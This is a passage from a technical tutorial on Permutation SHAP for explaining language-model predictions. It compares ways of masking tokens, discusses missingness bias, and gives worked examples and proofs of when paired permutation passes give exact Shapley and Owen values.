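| Padding tokens | Anna (pad) (pad) tea (pad) her | 4 | Tokens the model has little or no practice in reading |
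| Deletion | Anna tea her | 2 | Half the length, broken grammar, no sign of a gap |
| Attention mask | Anna, tea, her, at their old positions | 4 | Gaps in the numbering of positions |
| Plausible words | Anna brewed some tea for her | 4 | New content |

The model has learned associations for placeholders, as it has for other text. An ellipsis often marks a pause or an omission. An underscore, another common choice, suggests a worksheet with blanks to fill in.

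Merging neighboring placeholders affects the marginal contributions. Without merging, revealing a word always removes exactly one placeholder. In the merged version, revealing "into" removes one, while revealing "hot" leaves their number the same. Revealing a word in the middle of a longer hidden stretch splits one placeholder into two, so the recorded change in the score includes the effect of the extra placeholder.

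Padding tokens bring the texts in a batch to the same length. Software normally hides them from the model, and if it does so here, replacing a token with padding has the same effect as an attention mask. If it doesn't, the model receives a token it never learned to process. Some GPT-style models have no padding token, so users use the end-of-text token instead, which marked the end of a document in the training data.

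Deletion adds no new tokens, but it puts "tea" right next to "her" and moves both towards the start. It works better with larger units such as sentences, since a text usually still reads normally with one sentence removed.

An attention mask works inside the model. Each position draws on the tokens it can see with weights that add up to 1, and the mask sets the weights of hidden positions to 0. In the version that *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) describes, the remaining weights are then scaled up to add up to 1 again:

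$$\tilde a_{ij} = \frac{m_j\, a_{ij}}{\sum_k m_k\, a_{ik}}$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$, and $m_j$ is 1 for a visible token and 0 for a hidden one. If the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, hiding the middle token changes them to about 0.71, 0 and 0.29. Visible tokens keep their positions unless the software renumbers them. The hidden tokens then leave gaps that ordinary training text doesn't have, such as tokens at positions 1, 4 and 6 with nothing in between.

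Replacing masked tokens with plausible words gives the most natural input but also adds the most new information. For example, "Anna brewed some tea for her" suggests that a person comes next, so the score for "cup" falls partly because "for" was added, not only because "into" was removed.

Coalitions that hide the last word of the prompt need extra care, because the model then predicts what follows a placeholder or an earlier word. If every word is deleted or hidden, the model has no input, so some fixed text or a start-of-text marker has to remain.

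### Why GPT-style models differ from BERT

BERT, a 2018 language model from Google, learned by filling in missing words. Usually, 80% of the tokens chosen for prediction become a special mask token, 10% become a random word and 10% stay the same. These are the defaults in TensorFlow's *text.MaskValuesChooser*, which helps prepare this kind of training data. For example, "my dog is hairy" can become "my dog is [MASK]" or "my dog is apple". After seeing millions of such examples, the model has learned to respond to a missing word.

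GPT-style models, also called autoregressive models, are trained to predict the next token of ordinary text, so they don't need a mask token. One can add such a token to the vocabulary, but its embedding has no learned meaning without further training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes this point about padding tokens and all-zero embeddings as well, since an autoregressive model never learned to treat them as missing information. The model in that paper was trained with a mask token, so that token serves as its reference point for attribution.

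*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) and *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) both replace hidden words with a mask token and claim, in identical wording, that this avoids unnatural inputs. The claim is reasonable for a model trained on such a token, but it needs evidence for other models. Measurements on Gemma, described below, suggest that it doesn't hold there.

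Even BERT's training doesn't fully prepare it for Permutation SHAP, because only about 15% of the tokens were selected for prediction, whereas many coalitions hide most of the text. *shap 中 PartitionExplainer 原理解读与官方demo的调试笔记*, a blogger's debugging notes on the SHAP library, gives an example with DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, fine-tuned to judge whether a sentence is positive or negative. When all eleven tokens of "What a great movie! if you have no taste." were replaced by mask tokens, the model gave "positive" a probability of 0.33. The explanation therefore started from a base value of −0.69 in log-odds, which favours "negative" by two to one, although the masked input contained no information about the movie.

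### How the SHAP library's text masker works

The text masker in the SHAP library splits the input into tokens, replaces the hidden ones with a placeholder and joins everything into a new string. According to SHAP's documentation, the default placeholder is the tokenizer's own mask token, or "..." if it has none. The `collapse_mask_token` setting merges neighboring placeholders. Separator tokens stay in place, according to the debugging notes for versions 0.39 and 0.40.

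By default, the masker returns a string, which the model's tokenizer must split again, and the new split may differ from the original. For example, if "unic" is visible and "orns" is hidden, the tokenizer may divide "unic..." differently from "unicorns". The masker can also return token IDs instead of text.

The masker fills each coalition in one way, whereas Štrumbelj and Kononenko averaged over many random fills. Using a single fill requires fewer model runs but makes the result depend on that one placeholder.

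SHAP's unicorn example, with "cave" as the target, uses merged ellipses. When every token is masked, the whole prompt becomes a single "...", so the base value of −12.57 is the log-odds that "cave" follows an ellipsis. The ellipses probably help explain why the final "a" got the largest value, 4.80. While "a" is masked, the prompt ends in "...", and "cave" without an article would be odd there. Revealing "a" supplies the article and also removes the ellipsis from the end of the prompt, and its value combines both effects.

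### Captum's baselines and ReAGent's predicted words

Captum, a library for explaining PyTorch models, takes the replacement for masked tokens as an argument called the baseline. Its permutation sampling starts from the baseline and swaps in the real features. The baseline can be a single number or a full input of the same shape, so a user can supply another text with the same number of tokens to give each token its own replacement.

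If the user supplies no replacement values, the general method fills in zeros. A masked embedding becomes an all-zero vector, and a masked token number becomes token 0, which is an exclamation mark in GPT-2's vocabulary and the padding token in BERT's. GPT-2 would then receive the example coalition as "Anna ! ! tea ! her", which is a poor way to represent missing tokens.

Captum can also swap several tokens as one unit. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (2023) suggests this for words that depend on each other, such as a city and its state or a name and its pronoun. If "Mark" replaces "Anna" while "her" stays, the model's output may change because of the mismatch as well as the missing name.

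ReAGent uses a second model to choose the replacements. Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, start with random importance scores for the tokens of the context and then repeat a short cycle:

1. Pick 30% of the tokens at random.
2. Replace them with words predicted by RoBERTa, a relative of BERT that also learned by filling in gaps.
3. Measure how far the probability of the target falls.
4. Raise or lower the scores of the replaced tokens according to that fall, and adjust the other tokens' scores in the opposite direction.

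The cycle ends once RoBERTa can replace the 70% of tokens with the lowest scores and the model still ranks the target among its top three candidates. The final scores are the average of three separate runs.

ReAGent's scores aren't Shapley values. ReAGent replaces about the same share of the tokens each time, which leaves out most coalition sizes, and it rescales the scores to sum to 1 instead of to the change from the base value. Its replacement step could still supply the coalitions for Permutation SHAP, but this would require running RoBERTa as well.

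### A value is relative to what stood in the token's place

Chen and Guo (2026), in *Shapley in Context*, study the baseline Shapley value, whose definition specifies a fixed stand-in for each hidden piece of text, and apply it to financial language. One example explains why FinBERT, a BERT model for financial text, classifies a sentence about a company's "strong earnings for this quarter" as positive. The sentence scores 0.94 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the reference sentence, "The company reported financial statement for this year," scores −0.04.

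"Strong" gets 0.95, "earnings" 0.05 and "for this quarter" −0.02, which add up to the difference of 0.98. But the three values come from different comparisons. The value for "strong" compares it with no word at all, while the value for "earnings" compares it with "financial statement". The 0.05 therefore means that "earnings" sounds barely more positive than "financial statement" in this sentence, not that mentioning earnings has little effect.

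When "stable" replaces "strong", the sentence scores 0.87, "stable" gets 0.57 and "earnings" rises to 0.34. Chen and Guo attribute this to an interaction, since "stable" is vague until the reader knows what is stable.

Suppose the stand-in for unit $i$ changes from $r$ to $r'$ while the other stand-ins stay the same. The unit's value then changes by

$$\phi_i(r') - \phi_i(r) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} w_S \left[ f(r, S) - f(r', S) \right]$$

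where $w_S$ is the Shapley weight of coalition $S$, and $f(r, S)$ is the score when $S$ is visible and $r$ stands in place of unit $i$. If "weak" scores lower than an empty slot in every context, then comparing "strong" with "weak" gives it a higher value than 0.95 in the same model and sentence. The other words' values can move too, because "weak" now appears in the coalitions where "strong" is hidden.

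A second example, which shows the full calculation, uses BART-Large-MNLI to sort companies into sectors. The input is "The company is a leading AI lending marketplace." The two units are "AI" and "lending," and hiding a word means deleting it.

| Visible words | Probability of "technology" | Probability of "finance" |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| "AI" | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| "lending" | 0.05 | 0.82 |
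| Both | 0.56 | 0.33 |

For "technology", the value of "AI" is the average of 0.82 − 0.24 and 0.56 − 0.05, or about 0.55, and the value of "lending" is about −0.22. For "finance", the values are −0.31 for "AI" and 0.48 for "lending". Deletion works well here because all four sentences are good English, which is rarely true of a longer prompt's coalitions.

Chen and Guo also prove that these values meet certain expectations. For instance, a word's value can't be negative if the word scores at least as high as its stand-in in every context. Such guarantees hold for one set of stand-ins at a time. In an example about Tesla, "gross margin" gets 0.12 and "earnings" gets 0.04, which Chen and Guo read as a sign that margins matter more for the company. But "gross margin" replaced "figure" and "earnings" replaced "item", so part of the gap may come from the stand-ins.

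Chen and Guo consider two baselines for long documents and regard both as valid for different purposes. Using an empty text measures what each section adds for a reader who starts with nothing. Using last year's version of the document measures what has changed, so a section with the same wording in both years gets exactly 0, even if its content is alarming.

They used the empty baseline for the risk disclosures in Silicon Valley Bank's annual report for 2022, the year before the bank collapsed. ChatGPT-5.2 rated the risk 10 out of 10. Credit risks accounted for 4.04 of those points, and market and liquidity risks for 2.75. The split looks sensible, but it is weak evidence that the method finds real dangers, because the collapse may have been in the model's training data and the model also gave Wells Fargo's 2024 report a 10.

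### Replacements that ignore the context and replacements that fit it

Deleting a masked token, or replacing it with an ellipsis or one of Chen and Guo's stand-ins, doesn't take the other tokens into account, whereas RoBERTa predicts a replacement from the visible words. Work on SHAP often calls the first approach "interventional" and the second "conditional". They can give different attributions to a word that the model being explained never uses.

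Suppose the prompt is "She lives in Paris, France, and speaks", the target is "French", and only "Paris" and "France" can be masked. In this invented model, the score is 1 if the text contains "France" and 0 otherwise, and "Paris" has no effect. Replacements that ignore the context are random places, and one country in ten is France. Replacements that fit the context put "France" after "Paris" nine times out of ten. Averaged over many draws, the scores are:

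| Replacement | Both hidden | Only "Paris" visible | Only "France" visible | Both visible | Value of "Paris" | Value of "France" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the context | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Fits the context | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

When the replacements ignore the context, the SHAP values show which words the model responds to, so "Paris" gets 0. When the replacements fit the context, the values show how much knowing each word helps someone predict the model's output, including by helping them infer other words. "Paris" then gets 0.4 because someone who sees it can infer the country.

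Someone debugging a prompt usually wants to know what the model responds to, so the replacement for a hidden word should be chosen without regard to context. This can produce text like "Paris, Japan", which is rare in the model's training data. Using a second model to choose replacements that fit the context avoids such combinations, but it may choose the hidden word itself, so that hiding the word appears to have no effect.

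Replacing a token properly means averaging the score over many fitting replacements, each weighted by its probability. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem* uses BERT or RoBERTa to generate the replacements and approximates the average with a limited number of samples. Even with this approximation, the method took more than ten times as long as the other ways of removing tokens. Permutation SHAP would need that extra time for every coalition.

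### The objection that masked text is broken text

A model's score for "Anna ... ... tea ... her" depends both on which words are missing and on how the model handles unusual input. If the second effect is large, the SHAP values describe the model's response to malformed text.

The problem is well known from images. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) found that blacking out parts of a picture pushed classifiers towards unrelated classes and kept them from using what was still visible. Explanations from LIME, which also hides parts of the input, became indistinguishable from random ones.

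In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) measured how unlikely masked sentences are according to Gemma-2b, a small Google model. They used three attribution methods to pick the important tokens in movie-review sentences, replaced those tokens in various ways, and counted an input as unnatural if the model gave it a lower likelihood than 99% of the original sentences. The percentages below are for the instruction-tuned version.

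| Replacement | Tokens picked by gradient norm | Tokens picked by erasure | Tokens picked by Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 19.9 | 32.8 | 81.4 |
| Unknown-word token | 97.5 | 97.3 | 99.8 |
| Mask token | 94.8 | 93.3 | 98.5 |
| Zeroed attention | 80.9 | 62.6 | 74.1 |
| Fluent rewriting by another model | 1.4–8.3 | 1.3–10.9 | 1.7–6.4 |

Special tokens did worst, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that a mask token keeps the input natural. Deletion did much better in two of the three columns. A version of Gemma fine-tuned on the task classified at most 2.3% of the inputs as unnatural under any replacement, so results from a fine-tuned classifier don't apply to a general chat model. Gemma-2b is also far smaller than current leading models, which may handle missing tokens better.

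*OmniTrace* (2026), a method for tracing a response back to its sources in text, images, audio or video, compared two ways of hiding a randomly chosen text passage. Replacing every token in the passage with the average embedding lowered the log-probability of the response by 1.70 per token, whichever passage was hidden, which makes each response token about 5.5 times less likely. Using blank tokens instead lowered the log-probability by only 0.03 per token. For audio and video, the two replacements gave similar results, so a replacement that works for one kind of input can fail for another.

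How much this harms the values depends on the pattern of the damage. Let $u(S)$ be the score without any damage, and suppose each hidden unit costs a constant amount $c$ on top:

$$v(S) = u(S) - c\,(n - |S|) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \phi_i(v) = \phi_i(u) + c$$

Every value rises by $c$, which preserves the ranking but can change signs. With $c = 1.70$, a unit that lowers the score by 0.5 would appear to raise it by 1.2. If the damage occurs only once, as soon as anything is hidden, each value rises by $c/n$ instead, which matters little in a long prompt. Damage that varies with position or neighboring words is worse because it can change the ranking. Explaining the difference between two candidate words' log-probabilities removes any damage that lowers both equally.

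### Replies to the objection

One approach is to train the model on masked text so that it gets used to gaps. This is the most direct fix, but it requires access to the model and a lot of computation. The explanation may also describe the fine-tuned model rather than the original, and Zhao and Shan object to an earlier method for this reason.

Another response is to replace the masked tokens with natural text. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's fluent rewriting kept nearly all inputs within the normal range, but they had their editor models steer the sentence towards a different answer. Such replacements are useful for testing an explanation but unsuitable as neutral stand-ins for missing words.

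The image researchers greatly reduced the bias by using a vision transformer, which splits a picture into tokens, and dropping the hidden ones. The closest equivalents for text are deletion and attention masks. But hiding tokens disrupts text more than images because language depends on word order and grammar, as the Gemma results show.

*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) corrects the output instead. It measures the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class on masked and on full inputs, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the two distributions match. If a model picks each of four options equally often on full inputs, but picks the first 70% of the time and the others 10% each when words are masked, the bias is about 0.45.

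Their method, MCal, leaves the model unchanged and learns a linear adjustment of its logits, $R(z) = Wz + b$. It fits $W$ and $b$ so that predictions on masked inputs match those on the full inputs as closely as possible. It works best with a separate adjustment for each fraction of features masked, because the bias grows with that fraction. They tested it on medical data, including exam questions for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in which the string "UNKWORDS" replaced the hidden words. On brain scans, LIME and SHAP ranked features more accurately after the correction.

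MCal has a practical limit for text generation because it needs $m^2 + m$ parameters for $m$ possible outputs. A question with four answers requires 20 parameters, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens requires about 2.5 billion. Sridhar and colleagues suggest simpler versions of $W$ for such cases. The training goal also carries a risk, because it rewards restoring the answer even for masked inputs that have lost the evidence for it.

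One can also accept the objection and narrow the claim. The model does compute a score for "Anna ... tea ... her", and the SHAP values divide up the differences between such scores. The values therefore correctly measure what each word adds to a text full of ellipses. Whether that is close enough to the original question depends on how much the ellipses distort the scores.

### How far results move when the masking changes

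Zhao and Shan compared RoBERTa's replacements with random words and with random words of the same part of speech, on six GPT and OPT models of up to about 6.7 billion parameters. ReAGent needed far fewer steps with RoBERTa's words, stopping after 108 to 364 on average, compared with 3,126 to 4,878 with random words. But random words scored better in all six models on a test of how far the predictions shift when the important tokens are blanked out, and in four of the six on a companion test that keeps the important tokens.

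The comparison is slightly biased against RoBERTa, because the longer runs gave random words many more updates. The tests also set token embeddings to zero, so they evaluate natural replacements using unnatural ones. Still, the results don't support the assumption that more fluent text automatically produces more faithful scores.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh found that the ranking of attribution methods stayed much the same when they switched between their three editor models, but changed considerably when they used deletion, special tokens or zeroed attention instead. So when a study finds one method the most faithful, that result may depend on how it removed words. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) averages its results over deletion, attention masks and mask tokens. This makes them less dependent on any one option, but hides how much the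 results differ between the three.

In the same Gemma experiments, Kernel SHAP did no better than chance. On movie-review sentences, an editor had to replace 44% to 46% of the tokens to flip the fine-tuned model's answer, whether the tokens were picked by Kernel SHAP or at random. With erasure, which zeroes one token at a time, replacing 33% to 37% was enough. Erasure also feeds the model unnatural input, so unnatural input alone can't explain Kernel SHAP's failure. The experiment doesn't show whether Kernel SHAP failed because it hides many tokens at once, which takes the input further from normal text, or because it needs many samples.

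## Computing the values with permutations

Once the score, the units and the masking are fixed, every coalition has one number attached to it. Permutation SHAP estimates the average in the Shapley formula from a small sample of those numbers:

1. Mask every unit, run the model and note the score, which is the base value.
2. Draw a random order of the units.
3. Unmask the units one at a time in that order, running the model after each one. Credit each change in the score to the unit just unmasked.
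4. Mask everything again and repeat step 3 in the reverse order.
5. Average the two changes recorded for each unit.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 with new random orders and average the results.

Steps 2 to 5 make up one paired pass, also known as antithetic sampling. After $m$ passes with orders $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_m$ and their reverses $\bar\pi_1, \dots, \bar\pi_m$, the estimate for unit $i$ is

$$\hat\phi_i = \frac{1}{2m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \left[ v(P_i(\pi_k) \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i(\pi_k)) + v(P_i(\bar\pi_k) \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i(\bar\pi_k)) \right]$$

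Reversing the order swaps the units that come before $i$ with those that come after it, so each of the other units is visible in exactly one of the two measurements. A unit that comes first is measured once with all the others masked and once with all the others visible.

The permshap function in the R package kernelshap from ModelOriented (2025) masks the units first and then unmasks them in the same order. Masking A, then B, then C leaves B and C visible, then only C. Unmasking C, then B, then A produces the same coalitions, so the masking half of the loop covers the reverse order. The package also balances its orders so that each unit comes first once in a run of as many orders as there are units.

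Captum's sampling class draws 25 random orders by default and doesn't reverse them. A second class goes through all $n!$ orders, and its documentation advises using it only for inputs with fewer than about seven features. For the eight tokens of the Krusty Krab prompt, it would run the model more than 320,000 times to score only 256 coalitions.

### Why every complete order gives the right total

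Let $S_k$ be the set of the first $k$ units in some order, so that $S_0$ is empty and $S_n$ is the full set $N$. The changes along the order add up to

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} \left[ v(S_k) - v(S_{k-1}) \right] = v(S_n) - v(S_0) = v(N) - v(\emptyset)$$

Every score in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels.

A program has to go through the complete order. If it stops after two of three units, the third gets no value and the total falls short. SHAP's *Permutation explainer* notes that the SHAP library runs only complete orders for this reason.

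### A worked example

The scores in this example are invented. The prompt is again "The capital of France is" and the target is "Paris", but this time three units can be masked: "capital" (A), "France" (B) and "is" (C). "The" and "of" stay visible.

| Visible units | None | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of "Paris" | −12 | −11 | −9 | −12 | −5 | −11 | −8 | −4 |

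Suppose the random order is "capital", "France", "is". Unmasking "capital" raises the score from −12 to −11, "France" raises it to −5, and "is" raises it to −4. In the reverse order, unmasking "is" leaves the score at −12, "France" raises it to −8, and "capital" raises it to −4.

| | A, "capital" | B, "France" | C, "is" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order A, B, C | 1 | 6 | 1 | 8 |
| Order C, B, A | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
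| Average | 2.5 | 5 | 0.5 | 8 |

The averages are already the exact Shapley values, even though the pass skipped two of the eight coalitions. The model never ran with only "France" visible, or with only "capital" and "is" visible.

The interactions between tokens explain why. On their own, "capital" adds 1, "France" adds 3 and "is" adds nothing. "Capital" and "France" together add 7, which is 3 more than the sum of their separate effects. "France" and "is" together add 4, which is 1 more. The separate effects and these two extra amounts sum to the full rise of 8.

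An interaction affects the score only once all its members are visible, so in any single order the last member to appear is credited with all of it. If "capital" comes before "France", the 3 points they share are credited to "France", and in the reverse order they are credited to "capital". Averaging the two orders gives each word 1.5 of these points, the equal split that the Shapley value requires.

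Without the reverse order, even a larger sample can miss this split. To match it, "capital" has to come before "France" in exactly half of the orders, which is impossible with an odd number of orders, such as Captum's default of 25. If "capital" comes after "France" in 12 of the 25 orders, its value is 1 + 3 × 12/25 = 2.44 instead of 2.5.

### When three words interact

Now suppose the score with all three units visible is −1 instead of −4, and the other seven scores stay the same. The extra 3 points appear only when all three are visible, so they form a third-order interaction. The same paired pass gives changes of 1, 6 and 4 for A, B and C in the forward order, and 7, 4 and 0 in the reverse order. The averages are 4, 5 and 2.

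The exact values are 3.5, 6 and 1.5. Both sets add up to 11, the rise from −12 to −1, so checking the total does not reveal that the shares are wrong. "Is" received all 3 extra points in the first order, and "capital" received them in the reverse order. Averaging gives each of them 1.5 of those points and "France" none, although each of the three words should get 1.

Three units have six orders, which form three paired passes:

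| Paired pass | Values of A, B, C when the full score is −4 | Values of A, B, C when the full score is −1 |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C and C, B, A | 2.5, 5, 0.5 | 4, 5, 2 |
| A, C, B and B, C, A | 2.5, 5, 0.5 | 4, 6.5, 0.5 |
| B, A, C and C, A, B | 2.5, 5, 0.5 | 2.5, 6.5, 2 |
| Average of all three | 2.5, 5, 0.5 | 3.5, 6, 1.5 |

Every pass gives the same values if the tokens interact only in pairs. With the third-order interaction, "is" gets 0.5 in one pass and 2 in the other two, and only the average over all three passes is exact.

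The error becomes more uneven as more units take part in an interaction. A paired pass, whatever its order, gives half of the interaction to the member that comes first and half to the member that comes last. If ten words have an effect only when all ten are visible, each should get a tenth of the credit, but a single paired pass gives half each to two of them and 0 to the other eight.

Similarly, a single paired pass gives the three copies of the invoice total values of 1/2, 0 and 1/2 instead of 1/3 each. With only two copies, it gives 1/2 to each, which is exact.

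### The proof for pairwise interactions

SHAP's documentation claims that a single forward and reverse pass is exact for models with interactions of at most second order. Mayer and Wüthrich could find no proof of this in the literature, so they supplied one. If no interaction involves more than two units, the score has the form

$$v(S) = v(\emptyset) + \sum_{j \in S} b_j + \sum_{\{j,k\} \subseteq S} c_{jk}$$

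where $b_j$ is the separate effect of unit $j$ and $c_{jk}$ is the interaction between $j$ and $k$. Mayer and Wüthrich write the same thing more compactly with a matrix.

When unit $j$ becomes visible, the score changes by $b_j$ plus its interactions with all the units that are already there. In the original order, those are the units before $j$. In the reverse order, they are the units after $j$. The two changes are therefore

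$$b_j + \sum_{k \text{ before } j} c_{jk} \qquad \text{and} \qquad b_j + \sum_{k \text{ after } j} c_{jk}$$

and their average is

$$b_j + \frac{1}{2} \sum_{k \neq j} c_{jk}$$

This expression doesn't depend on the order, so every paired pass gives the same result. The average over all passes, which is the Shapley value, therefore equals it. In the first version of the Paris example, $b$ is 1, 3 and 0 for the three words, $c_{AB}$ is 3, $c_{BC}$ is 1 and $c_{AC}$ is 0. The value for "France" is then 3 + (3 + 1)/2 = 5.

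The order doesn't have to be random. Mayer and Wüthrich point out that it is enough to take the units in numbered order and then in reverse. For a prompt, that would mean unmasking the words from left to right and then from right to left.

The proof also provides a test for interactions among three or more units. If two paired passes give different values and the score has no random noise, there is at least one such interaction. Matching values don't rule out such an interaction. In the second version of the example, the pass A, B, C and the pass C, B, A agree because they use the same two orders. In a longer prompt, two different orders can also leave the same unit in the middle of an interacting trio, and then both passes have the same error.

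Whether a prompt meets the condition depends on the score as well as the model. If three words each multiply the target's probability by a fixed factor, one paired pass gives exact values when the score is log-probability, but not when it is probability.

### Additive recovery

A prompt often contains parts that have little to do with each other. Suppose one sentence gives a patient's name and another gives the day of an appointment, and the score is the summed log-probability of the answer "Maria, Tuesday". If the name in the answer depends only on the first sentence and the day only on the second, the score is a sum of two parts:

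$$v(S) = v_1(S \cap G_1) + v_2(S \cap G_2)$$

Here $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the words of the two sentences. Mayer and Wüthrich prove that a single order, even without its reverse, then gives each sentence the correct total, however complicated the interactions within that sentence are. They call this the additive recovery property.

The proof uses the same cancellation as before. Unmasking a word from the second sentence leaves $v_1$ unchanged, so $v_1$ changes only when words from the first sentence are unmasked. The changes credited to those words therefore add up to the difference between $v_1$ with every word unmasked and $v_1$ with every word masked, regardless of how many words from the second sentence come in between.

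The property determines each group's total but not how that total is divided within the group. Mayer and Wüthrich also prove that if the units in a group interact only in pairs, and not with units outside the group, one paired pass gives each unit its exact value. This holds even if there are higher-order interactions elsewhere in the input.

In their example with five units, the first two interact only with each other, and the other three form a separate group with more complicated interactions.

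| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Unit 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley value | −0.8153 | −0.1830 | −1.1116 | 0.5998 | 0.7837 |
| One paired pass | −0.8153 | −0.1830 | −1.5522 | 1.4810 | 0.3431 |
| Error | 0 | 0 | −0.4406 | 0.8812 | −0.4406 |

The errors follow the pattern from the Paris example, where the word in the middle of the order was off by −1 and the other two by 0.5 each. Unit 4 is off by twice as much as units 3 and 5, in the opposite direction, so it came between them in the order. The third-order interaction among these units must be about −2.64, six times the error of unit 3.

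Kernel SHAP, the regression method, lacks this property. With paired coalitions, it is also exact if the whole score has only pairwise interactions. But in the five-unit example, it gave unit 1 a value of −0.8593 after 100 samples, even though the third-order interaction involves only units 3 to 5. Mayer and Wüthrich consider this a strong argument for the permutation version, because its errors in one part of the input don't spread to the others.

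Real prompts will rarely separate so cleanly, since masking one sentence can change how a language model processes the next. But an interaction of size $c$ between the groups can change a group's total by at most $|c|$, so a small interaction has only a small effect.

Mayer and Wüthrich also suggest using the variation between passes to find such groups. In a second example, with nine units in three groups of three, they computed the covariances of the paired estimates. Within the first group, each unit's estimate had a variance of 1.85 and a covariance of −0.92 with each of the other two, because when one estimate is too high, the others tend to be too low. Between groups, the covariance was 0. In practice, the covariances are themselves estimates, so a threshold is needed to separate real ones from noise.

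For text, this could show which words the model treats as a unit, but it would miss two words that interact only with each other. Each word gets the same value in every paired pass, so their estimates don't vary and their covariance is 0. Comparing the values from single orders, before averaging each with its reverse, would reveal such pairs. In the first version of the Paris example, "capital" gets 1 in one order and 4 in the other.

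### Does it matter that language has an order?

Words can be unmasked in any order, just as Shapley's players can join in any order. The visible words always keep their places in the text, which preserves the word order that a sentence's meaning depends on. The order of unmasking only determines which word gets credit for which part of the change.

Word order still affects the values because it affects the scores. "The France of capital is" would be a different prompt, with its own eight scores and its own values. It doesn't matter that GPT-style models process text from left to right, because all the visible words are already in place when the model scores the target.

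The objection has more force when one unit depends on another. The text a model has already generated depends on the prompt, so it may seem wrong to give equal weight to orders in which the generated text appears first. Asymmetric Shapley values allow for this by giving some orders more weight than others, or no weight at all:

$$\phi_i^{w} = \sum_{\pi} w(\pi) \left[ v(P_i(\pi) \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i(\pi)) \right], \qquad w(\pi) \geq 0, \quad \sum_{\pi} w(\pi) = 1$$

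Setting every weight to $1/n!$ gives the ordinary Shapley value. Any other choice of weights still satisfies efficiency, linearity and the dummy axiom, because each order satisfies them on its own. But it generally violates symmetry, so two units that play the same role in every coalition can get different values.

Take the word "subterranean" again, where the target is "ranean" and the two units are the prompt and the token "subter". Suppose the log-probability of "ranean" is −12 with both units masked, −9 with only the prompt visible, −0.3 with only "subter" visible, and −0.1 with both visible.

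| Orders allowed | Value of the prompt | Value of "subter" |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.6 | 10.3 |
| Prompt first | 3 | 8.9 |
| "Subter" first | 0.2 | 11.7 |

Requiring the prompt to come first nearly doubles its value. The prompt still gets no credit for leading the model to write "subter", because "subter" is masked when the prompt's contribution is measured. If masking instead filled the gap with the model's own continuation of the prompt, it would often restore "subter" and give the prompt more credit.

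Restricting the order needs a reason, since it can determine the result. If the three copies of the invoice total can be added only in reading order, the first copy gets a value of 1 and the others get 0, although the model would do just as well with any of them. If only the opposite order is allowed, the last copy gets the 1 instead. The words of an ordinary prompt usually have no dependence that would justify either choice, so the symmetric version is the better default.

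An estimator of asymmetric values samples only the allowed orders. If the prompt must precede the generated text, for example, it shuffles the prompt's units and the generated units separately, then places the generated units after the prompt's. Reversing the whole order would put the generated text first, so each list has to be reversed separately. An order and its reversal in this sense again give exact values if there are only pairwise interactions. Together, the two orders split an interaction within a list equally between its two units and assign an interaction between the lists entirely to the generated unit, as intended.

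### What the SHAP library runs by default for text

The SHAP library doesn't use Permutation SHAP for language models by default. The `algorithm` argument of its general interface, `shap.Explainer`, defaults to "auto", which SHAP's current documentation describes only as an attempt to make the best choice for the model and masker.

An older version of SHAP's *_explainer.py*, the source file for this interface, contains the actual rule. It first looks for methods designed for particular types of models, such as decision trees. For other models, the choice depends on the masker:

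| Masker | Algorithm |
|---|---|
| Table of data, features masked independently | Exact up to 10 features, permutation above that |
| Table of data, features grouped in a tree | Exact up to 32 features, permutation above that |
| Text or images, with a clustering | Partition |
| Anything else | Permutation |

SHAP's text masker comes with a clustering, a tree that groups neighboring pieces of the input, so SHAP uses the partition explainer for text. SHAP's *Partition explainer* confirms that this is the default for text and images, and SHAP's *Text Data Explanation Benchmarking* names the same explainer for DistilBART, the summarization model. Under this rule, the values for "cave" in the unicorn prompt also come from the partition explainer.

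The choice can be overridden by name:

```python
explainer = shap.Explainer(model, tokenizer, algorithm="permutation")
print(type(explainer))
```

The second line is a useful check with any version of the library, because the explainer becomes an instance of the class it selects.

The partition explainer computes Owen values, which also restrict the orders of unmasking. Members of a group must be next to each other in the order, as must members of any smaller group inside it. If the tree groups "capital" with "France" and leaves "is" by itself, "is" can come before or after the pair but not between them, which leaves four of the six orders.

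In the first version of the Paris example, the Owen values are 2.5, 5 and 0.5, the same as the Shapley values. This is no coincidence. The reverse of an allowed order is always allowed as well, so the four orders form two paired passes, and each is exact when there are only pairwise interactions. The two kinds of value differ only when three or more units interact, as in the second version:

| Orders allowed | "capital" | "France" | "is" |
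|---|---|---|---|
| All six (Shapley values) | 3.5 | 6 | 1.5 |
| "Capital" and "France" next to each other (Owen values) | 3.25 | 5.75 | 2 |
| Reading order only (asymmetric) | 1 | 6 | 4 |

The Owen values first split the third-order interaction between the pair and "is", so "is" gets half and each word in the pair gets a quarter. A different tree would split it differently.

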